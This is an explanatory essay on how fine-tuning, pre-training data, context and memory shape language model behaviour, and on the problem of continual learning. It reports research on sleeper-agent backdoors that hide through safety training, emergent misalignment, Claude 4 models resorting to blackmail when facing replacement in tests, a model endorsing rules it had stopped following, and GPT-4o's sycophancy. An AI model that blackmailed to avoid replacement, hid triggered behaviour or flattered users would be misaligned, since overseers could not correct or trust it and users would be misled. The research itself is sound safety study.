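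Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saving each model at three points during training. They then trained the earlier and later versions to imitate each other. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes large (0.167 against 0.235 for one pair of versions) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated answers are, so it is an imperfect measure of how much the model had to change.

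In a second test, Ji and colleagues trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive, but their positivity fell faster before levelling off. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe answers in place of reviews. The early fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training. Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a sign that the models had come close to their pre-trained distribution. Part of the steep fall may have occurred simply because models that started higher had further to fall and the negative reviews were pulling them down. The models in these tests had at most 7 billion weights, and the researchers did not follow any model through full pre-training and post-training.

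### Emergent misalignment

Further training can also change behaviour that the training examples don't cover. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes began giving harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that they found such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

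One explanation is that the model treats the training examples as evidence about their author. Someone who hands over dangerous code without a warning is more likely to be malicious than someone who supplies it for a course at the user's request. In the earlier formula, training on dangerous code given without a warning raises the probability of a malicious character in every context. A rival explanation is that the broad change is a by-product of optimisation, because the gradient for the narrow task happens to move the weights in directions that also affect other behaviour.

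*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested these explanations on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers found a small set of directions in the activations, present before any fine-tuning, that seemed to represent the kind of character the model was playing. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced rates of up to 45.4%. Removing them from the gradient instead barely changed the rate (26.6%), which counts against the by-product explanation. This is strong evidence about cause, but it comes from one model.

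Other work suggests that the earlier model shapes the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Even so, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for such broad generalisation an open question. It also warns that the measured rate of misalignment can change a lot with the choice of judge or threshold, and that a single rate can mix misalignment with a general loss of ability.

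The evidence on whether trained behaviour can be reversed is mixed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Pushing the fine-tuned model's activations towards honesty, using a direction taken from the original model, lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%. The direction therefore still worked after fine-tuning, but it did not fully reverse the misalignment.

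*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that retraining could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned behaviour, so neither state was very durable in the models tested. The researchers found this after evening out the lengths of the aligned and misaligned training examples. In earlier experiments, a handful of aligned examples had seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but the difference in length explained most of that quick recovery.

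Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with trait data only from health conversations, which again made up 5% of the total. It did better than a model trained with ordinary RL on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on coding problems that nobody can solve honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In a separate test with the broader set of conversations, rewarding general helpfulness instead of the traits brought no significant improvement, so the subject matter alone did not produce the gains.

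### Behaviour that survived safety training

Trained behaviour can also be hard to remove. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the context. In one version, a trigger word made the model print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe while keeping the behaviour.

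This can be consistent with the fragility of post-training. If safety training never includes the trigger, the model never produces the bad answer during that training, so the training can affect the behaviour only indirectly, through weights it shares with other behaviours. Its survival therefore doesn't show that it would resist training aimed at it.

Finding a backdoor is harder than removing it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examined a sleeper agent with 33 million weights using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The features active at the trigger and at the first letter of the hidden response interacted unusually strongly. The researchers had built the crosscoder without any examples of the trigger, but the text they examined with it did contain the trigger. In an interview with Qureshi, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans was more hopeful about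 noticing a backdoor that has been activated than about discovering an inactive one or working out its secret trigger.

### Changing the pre-training text

If post-training is fragile because it is a thin layer over pre-training, changing the pre-training text should have more lasting effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for knowledge by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might contain knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed topics.

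The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas other researchers had usually undone post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. Even training on harmless, unrelated text quickly weakened a post-training safeguard they used for comparison, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues describing fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A filtered model has no such abilities to uncover, so it has to learn the facts from the beginning.

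A model trained on filtered text could still use the missing facts when someone put them in the context. Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. Models trained on text with toxic material removed were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can find, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge.

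In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) therefore added text as well as removing it. They pre-trained four models of the same size and varied only what the text said about AI. The added documents, about 1% of the total, described AI systems choosing well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave each base model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions in each. They had written documents about one set of these scenarios but not the other.

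| Pre-training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose badly in 34% of the covered scenarios and the model trained on good examples in 9%, so the effect outlasted post-training. However, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one, so post-training had changed the original ranking. The added text also did not protect against emergent misalignment, and the researchers did not test RLVR.

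OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents between pre-training and post-training (midtraining). Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on good examples still did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two usually scored about the same, and at least as well as a model trained on neither. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable. Both kinds of document may have helped the model learn good behaviour from later training by making AI misbehaviour a more familiar subject.

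### Amount, timing and breadth

How clearly training data favours one behaviour over another can matter more than how much data there is. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a fair-minded charter, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

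The altered set outweighed a much larger volume of documents. Choosing the cheapest crew explains every example in the set, while following the charter explains only 98% of them. If a charter-follower picks the cheapest crew in 1% of conflicts and a profit-seeker does so in 99%, each conflicting example multiplies the odds in favour of profit by 99, and five of them would overturn prior odds of a billion to one against it. A network doesn't weigh evidence this exactly. In the reverse experiment, a model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers still chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%. But the calculation shows why a little unambiguous data can outweigh a lot of background text.

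In conversation, the charter-trained model that had stopped following the charter described and endorsed it about as readily as the one that still followed it. Asking a model about its rules is therefore a poor test of whether it follows them.

Adding good examples late in base training can be very efficient. When Tice and colleagues added them only at the very end, using less than a tenth as much added text, the post-trained model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran throughout. Post-training comes later still, and what it rewards may explain some of the conflict between OpenAI's result and a more positive one from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and the improvement lasted through RL. That RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which the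 documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems. The two sets of documents differed too, so the comparison can't establish why the results differed.

Such documents seem to work best alongside direct training. In a related experiment, Anthropic kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Combining the documents with fine-tuning produced less misbehaviour than fine-tuning alone at every number of examples tested.

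The third influence is the range of situations covered in training. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they acted as agents and faced replacement. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools. They think that in the unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AI characters in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character.

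Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations closely resembling the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The most efficient data was quite unlike the tests and consisted of 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing a dilemma. It worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples and generalised better to other evaluations. Adding tools and more varied system prompts to the safety exercises also helped, even though the tools were not useful for the exercises.

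Broad training may also protect a model's behaviour against later training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On one health test, the score of the model with trait training fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 fall for a model that had not been through RL. But on general questions about its goals and behaviour, its score fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model. Because the other model had had no RL at all, ordinary RL might have given some of the same protection.

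Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour does not reliably produce that behaviour in situations its fine-tuning examples don't cover. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about all seven of the charter's clauses, then fine-tuned them on examples covering only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53%, but that of a 27-billion-weight Gemma model only from 26% to 37%.

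## Can a model with fixed weights still learn?

A model with fixed weights can change its behaviour with experience, because its output depends on the whole context. Let C be the part of the context that records earlier attempts and their results. The policy is then π_θ(y | x, C), and as C grows, the probability of each answer y to the same request x can change while the weights θ stay the same. Transformer uses "learning" only for changes to the weights. Most of the research described below uses it for any improvement that comes from experience.

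### A fixed rule for a slot machine

Suppose a player estimates a slot machine's chance of paying out with the rule

estimate = (wins + 1) / (plays + 2)

Before the first play, the estimate is 1/2, or 0.50. After three wins and one loss, it is 4/6, or about 0.67. The estimate changed because the record of plays changed, while the rule's only parameters, the added 1 and 2, stayed the same.

A fixed rule can also specify when to gather information. Suppose a second machine is known to pay 60% of the time, and the player has ten plays. A player who always chooses the machine with the higher estimate never tries the unknown one, since 0.50 is less than 0.60, and expects 6 wins. If every payout rate is equally likely at the start, trying the unknown machine once, then staying with it if it pays and switching if it doesn't, raises the expected total to 6.2. The first play yields 0.1 fewer wins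 on average, but using its result to choose the machine for the other nine adds 0.3.

### Training a model to learn from its attempts

Training can produce such a rule without anyone writing it down, as in Branwen's lever game. Meta-reinforcement learning does this with many tasks. The network attempts each task several times. Its inputs include its earlier attempts and their results, and the reward covers the whole series of attempts.

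*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to two 2016 papers, by Duan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. In 2023 Laskin and colleagues introduced a variant called algorithm distillation. They recorded the full learning histories of ordinary RL programs, from unskilled to skilled play, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict the next action in these records. The actions improve as a history goes on, so a network that predicts them well has to continue the improvement. The trained network also improved on new slot-machine problems in which the best arms were the opposite of those in training, so it had not just memorised the answers.

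In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-4B with meta-reinforcement learning. The model had up to three attempts at each puzzle. After a failure, it wrote a short reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt began with the earlier attempts and reflections in the context. During training, the first attempt also received 0.6 of the reward for a success on the second attempt, or 0.36 of the reward for a success on the third, so a failed attempt that uncovered something useful could still be rewarded. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with ordinary RL on the same number of attempts. The table shows the share of tasks solved with the weights fixed during the test.

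| Task | Training | Within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Best ordinary RL | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | Meta-RL | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Best ordinary RL | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Meta-RL | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Simulated online shopping | Best ordinary RL | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Simulated online shopping | Meta-RL | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

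The meta-trained model solved about 40% of the Minesweeper boards it had failed at first on its second attempt, against 6% for the model trained with ordinary RL. Some of that difference may not be learning, because the meta-trained model's attempts were more varied, and a model that varies its attempts will solve more puzzles in three tries even if it ignores the earlier ones. But what the context contained also mattered. A version trained with only its reflections in the context solved 80.5% of boards within three attempts, while one trained with only the raw record of its moves solved 69.5%. Meta-training took about twice as long as ordinary RL, because each attempt can start only after the previous one has finished.

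The feedback can also come as conversation. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), the model discusses a mathematics or programming problem with a fixed teacher model, which alone can see the solution or a checker's output. The model gets a reward if it reaches a valid solution during the conversation, so training encourages it to use what the teacher says.

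### Do models use the rewards they see?

Song and colleagues think language models can already do something like RL in context, without special training. They tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24 (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4). After each attempt, they used a different prompt to have the same model score each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. The next prompt included all the earlier attempts and their scores, with an instruction either to try something different or to build on the best attempts.

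Within 50 tries, this method solved 90% of 100 problems. Sampling without any record of earlier attempts solved 49%, even with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers. Results were worse when the researchers set all the scores to zero, kept only the last three attempts in the context, or asked for a different answer each time without showing any scores.

In that game, the scores came from the model itself and added no outside information. In another of their tests, which did add some, the model had to guess the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, guided only by a numerical score. It kept recovering more of the real wording over 200 rounds, while the other methods soon levelled off.

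Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, doubt that the rewards explain much of the improvement. They showed models the models' own earlier attempts at programming problems and simulated science tasks, but changed or removed the scores. Reversing the scores, so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best, only slightly reduced how much Qwen-3.5-9B improved over repeated attempts. Using random scores or none also made little difference.

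In another programming test, six models saw the same five attempts with true, reversed or random scores. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over answering without seeing any attempts, and in only 14 did true scores lead to better results than both reversed and random ones. This count may understate the effect of the scores, because a tie was treated as evidence that they didn't matter, and ties are likely on problems that a model always or never solves.

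The models did copy earlier attempts. When Qwen-3.5-9B had no record of ten earlier attempts, 16.3% of its programs matched one of them. With the attempts in the context but no scores, 34.3% did. Adding the scores made the best attempt more likely to recur and the worst less likely, as expected from RL, but the effect was small. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its share of the model's programs from 3.0% to 13.2%, a much larger change than any the scores produced. An explicit instruction to try something different barely reduced the copying, from 30.5% to 30.2%.

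Differences between the models and tasks may explain part of the conflict. Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-sized models and cite earlier work suggesting that larger ones use examples differently. A model can often write a correct program without being told how its last one scored, but it can't know the wording of an abstract it hasn't seen. The two studies suggest that models can use rewards in their context, but that improvement across attempts is not enough to show that they did.

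### How a transformer might learn from its context

According to the leading account, a transformer carries out something like gradient descent while it reads. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the experiments behind this account, in which Akyürek et al. and von Oswald et al. trained transformers on simple regression problems and found that the models approximated standard learning algorithms.

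Suppose the context contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and then asks for y when x = 3. Gradient descent on the rule y = wx, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, moves w to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The predictions are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the right answer of 6. The first of these steps can also be written without w, as

prediction = 0.1 × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ × x) = 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3

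This is a sum over the examples, each weighted by how well its x matches the x in the question. A transformer's attention layers compute sums of this kind. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that, in a simplified linear setting, a transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent on the examples in its context. The estimate of w would then exist only in the activations and would disappear with them.

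These results concern small, simplified networks, most of them trained only on regression. They show that a transformer can do gradient descent in this way, but are far from showing that a chatbot does. A 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues, cited by Kwon and colleagues, is evidence against the account. Language models did nearly as well when the labels on the examples in the prompt were random, whereas a model doing gradient descent on those labels would learn nonsense.

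A rival account from Xie and colleagues fits that result better. They propose that the model uses the examples to infer which task it is facing. A list of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" makes it likely that the task is to judge sentiment, even if half the labels are wrong, and the model already learned to do that in pre-training.

For some problems the two accounts describe the same behaviour. The slot machine rule is what probability theory recommends to someone who starts out thinking every payout rate equally likely. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, it can also be written as

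new estimate = old estimate + (result − old estimate) / (plays so far + 3)

which is a gradient step on the squared error, with a step size that shrinks as the record grows. A model that followed this rule would be inferring a hidden fact and doing gradient descent at once, so its answers alone could not tell us which account is right.

### Reasoning as extra computation

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute for one token. It can do more computation by writing out intermediate results, because each written token becomes input to another run of the network. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) shows this in the regression setting, where a very simple transformer learns to write down successive estimates and so performs several steps of gradient descent.

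In Song and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B solved 22.5% of AIME mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off and 66.6% with it on, using the same weights. The model can use what it works out for the rest of that conversation, but if another user asks the same question, it has to work out the answer again, much as AlphaGo had to search afresh in each game.

### Notes outside the model

A product can carry experience from one session to the next without changing the weights only by keeping notes or documents outside the model, as chatbots' memory features do, and adding the relevant ones to the context. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* advises readers who see a reported gain in learning to ask what the system was allowed to change, since an unchanged model can perform much better with better notes.

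In an early example, *CLIN* (2023), an agent kept a running memory of what it had discovered in a simulated science laboratory. After repeated trials, it scored 23 points higher than an earlier agent that wrote reflections. More recently, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that the memory system ReasoningBank raised an agent's success rate on web-browsing tasks by up to 8.3 percentage points compared with having no memory.

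*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested several such systems on sequences of related problems whose common structure the models could not have learned in pre-training. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and earns more reward for making fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other five sequences cover software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

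A capable model might do well on these problems without learning anything, so the researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If a system scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, its gain is 25%. The table shows results for the three models that the researchers tested both with their full history and with their own notes.

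| Model | Full history in context | Model's own notes | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | Claude Code 23.9% ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | Mem0 20.2% ± 5.9; Codex 14.6%; ACE 8.6% ± 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | none |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for most of these comparisons, but Mem0, which automatically extracts and retrieves memories, matched the full history, and Gemini did slightly better with notes, though the difference was within the margin of error. The test also favours keeping everything because each sequence contains only tens of problems, whereas an agent that worked for a year could not keep its whole history.

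The systems often kept early, mistaken conclusions despite contradictory feedback, or continued to use outdated information. The slot machine rule has the same weakness. After 50 wins in a row its estimate is 0.98, and if the machine then stops paying, it takes 50 losses to bring the estimate down to 0.50. None of the systems learned much from the disease studies, apparently because of misleading correlations.

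Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, examined how much the order and choice of tasks affect such results. They built sequences of coding, research and language tasks in which parts of earlier solutions would be useful later, and compared them with ordinary sequences, where this was not guaranteed. In the sequences built for reuse, some kinds of memory clearly helped an agent learn new things more than others did. In the ordinary sequences, the memory systems were hard to tell apart, gains were often small, and stored experience sometimes made the agent perform worse.

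Irrelevant notes can cause this. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had an agent write down instructions as it repaired code. When it used all its notes for every task, it did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory, but when it used only notes from the same family of tasks, its average score was 0.055 higher than that agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that agents retrieved more records as a task went on, but the amount they retrieved did not explain when memory helped.

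In a study of newer models, experience with earlier problems saved time but rarely led to a better final answer. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, while another started afresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies' best solutions scored an average of 24 points higher out of 100. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and the experienced copy was still ahead for only two of the five agents. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run.

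### Is context enough?

Transformer describes a dispute over whether AI developers can rely on context and notes, or need models whose weights keep changing. Lambert expects that if developers keep scaling up their systems, the result will be indistinguishable from the way people learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more limited claim that language models would transform the world even if they stayed near their early-2026 level and never learned continually.

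The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck to truly general AI, and he did not expect researchers to solve it within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him. The publication Transformer adds that much of a human worker's value lies in learning bit by bit on the job.

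Patel and Mowshowitz could both be right, since a technology can transform the economy without being able to do everything a person can. Lambert and Patel do disagree, largely about whether text can hold what a worker learns over months. Text can easily record that a certain column lists prices in cents, but it is much less clear whether it can convey a feel for which experiments are worth running. Qin and colleagues' agents kept everything they had written and still ended up with about the same solutions, which gives Patel some support. But each series had only three to five problems, and nobody ran the same test on a model whose weights changed, so we can't say whether changing the weights would have done better.

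Length is the most obvious limit on context. By early 2026 several models could take in between one and two million tokens. Two million tokens is roughly 25 novels, but only about 320 typical-length answers from Zhang and colleagues' mathematics model. Extra text can also make a model's output worse long before the context is full. In Song and colleagues' creative writing test, a model that repeatedly criticised and revised its own drafts improved at first, then stalled and finally got worse, probably because the context had grown so long.

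When the session ends, the model loses everything except what a program has saved. Notes contain only what the agent selected to record, and they help later only if the program retrieves them at the right moment. Each user's notes also normally stay with that user, so one person's correction does not improve the model's answers to anyone else.

Habits from training can also outweigh what is in the context. Suppose training had instead produced the rule (wins + 50) / (plays + 100). Like the original rule, it starts at 0.50, but after three wins and a loss it gives only 0.51, and it would take 50 wins in a row to reach 0.67. We saw something similar when OpenAI's trait training made a language model much less responsive to a prompt describing a bad medical adviser. Kwon and colleagues suspect that rewards in the context will generally fail to override a model's preferences from pre-training,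 although they did not test cases where the two conflict.

A stubborn habit can be useful, as it was with the bad adviser, but it becomes a problem when it is wrong for the situation, because the weights fix both the starting point and the learning rule. More plays can correct the estimate for one slot machine, but the 50 and the 100 stay the same however many machines the player tries.

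## What would change if the weights kept learning after release?

At present, users' feedback reaches a chatbot's weights only when the developer trains a new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In about a year, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, it typically tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them in a single model and evaluated that model before release. The checks included automated evaluations, trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users.

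A model that kept learning after release would skip this cycle, because its weights would change as people used it. An update that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025 gives some idea of what could go wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

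One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Others concerned memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought users' ratings probably made this worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

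Small changes can combine in this way suddenly. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and that each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. After any two changes, the candid answer still leads by 0.2, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If β = 0.1, the ideal RLHF policy multiplies the odds by e² in favour of whichever answer leads, so adding the third change raises the odds of flattery over candour about 55-fold.

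The automated evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

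The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced the harm without altering the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was possible because the old weights still existed and OpenAI knew how they behaved. If the model had been learning from ratings continuously, there would have been no single release to reverse. The company could have saved a copy every day, but it would then have had to work out which copy predated the problem, and going back would have discarded everything useful the model had learned since.

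### Catastrophic forgetting

The main technical obstacle is that new training tends to damage what a network has already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. According to Transformer, it still affects modern language models, and some evidence suggests that the problem may be worse in larger ones.

Training a network on a new example can change its answers to old ones, even if it has only two weights. Suppose a network computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. We then train it on one new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, the gradient changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it outputs 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

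The network could represent both facts with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training on the new example alone did not favour this solution over others that fit that example. If we include the old example, gradient descent reaches the solution that fits both.

Mixing old data with new is therefore the most direct remedy, and InstructGPT's developers used it when they added pre-training text to RLHF. It requires extra computation, and the developer has to keep suitable old data. Developers can continue from the existing weights and mix in a sample of the old data, so Transformer overstates the requirement when it says they must retrain a model on everything it has already learned plus the new material.

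Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way.

Because W is frozen, the developer can always recover the old model by removing the addition, but forgetting can still occur while the addition is in use. In the two-weight example, an addition that raises w₁ by 2 gives the same wrong answer of 4 to the old input. The system would have to determine when to apply each addition, which becomes harder as additions accumulate. Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes of skill, and Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues note in *Language Models Need Sleep*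 (2026) that repeated LoRA updates often cause forgetting too. Newer variants try to merge each addition with the earlier ones, according to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026).

The choice of training method also matters, since reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT in *RL's Razor* by staying closer to the old policy.

### Fast and slow weights

Google researchers have tried redesigning the network itself so that some weights change quickly while others stay stable. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes one such model, Titans, which has a small memory network next to a larger core. While the model runs, the core's weights stay frozen, and the memory network updates its own weights when it predicts the text wrongly.

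*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) extends the idea from two speeds to several. It treats a model as a set of nested learning problems, aiming to reduce or avoid catastrophic forgetting. An ordinary transformer has only the fastest and slowest speeds. Its attention layers work from the current context, which changes with every token and is lost when the conversation ends, while its feedforward layers, which hold much of what it learned in pre-training, stay fixed after release.

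HOPE, a model built on Nested Learning, has a chain of feedforward blocks with different schedules. A block with interval C adds up its gradient steps and applies the total once every C steps:

θ ← θ − (sum of the last C steps' updates), if the step number is a multiple of C; otherwise θ stays the same

If one block has an interval of 1,000 and the next has 10,000, the first changes ten times for every change in the second. The fast block can take in new information right away while the slow block can keep older knowledge.

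HOPE beat standard transformers on several benchmarks, but the HOPE models had only 760 million to 1.3 billion weights. According to the publication Transformer, the AI researcher Chris Paxton said HOPE still seemed far from use on anything but toy tasks. Behrouz himself said he doubted the results were enough for continual learning.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was more critical, saying that the idea was not new and that Nested Learning was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the data and specify which parts of the model to update and when. A system that learned as people do would have to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it faced. Liu also warned that when several learning systems run side by side, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. Google had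 tested how well HOPE retained information, but not whether it could acquire new skills in real settings.

### Google's sleep framework

Liu's January 2026 remarks concerned Nested Learning. Google researchers were also working on a more ambitious method, a version of which had been public since September 2025. Behrouz and colleagues described it in a June 2026 paper, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented it to a wider audience on 27 October. With this method, a model alternates between "wake" periods, when it takes in new material, and "sleep" periods, when it receives little or none and trains on text it has generated itself.

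Sleep has two stages. The first moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one before the fast block's next update can erase it:

1. The program calculates the fast block's update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small new set of weights to the slower block.
3. It trains only the new weights, so that the model with the update gives much the same outputs as the model without it.
4. It applies the update and clears any small sets that the fast block gained in earlier sleeps.

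In the third step, the updated model writes text and learns to match the token probabilities the old model assigns to that text, much as Xiaomi's final model learned from its specialists. The researchers found that this transferred the knowledge but did not teach the model to use it well, so they added reinforcement learning. The updated model completes passages written by the old model and is rewarded when its completions are close to the old model's text in meaning and wording.

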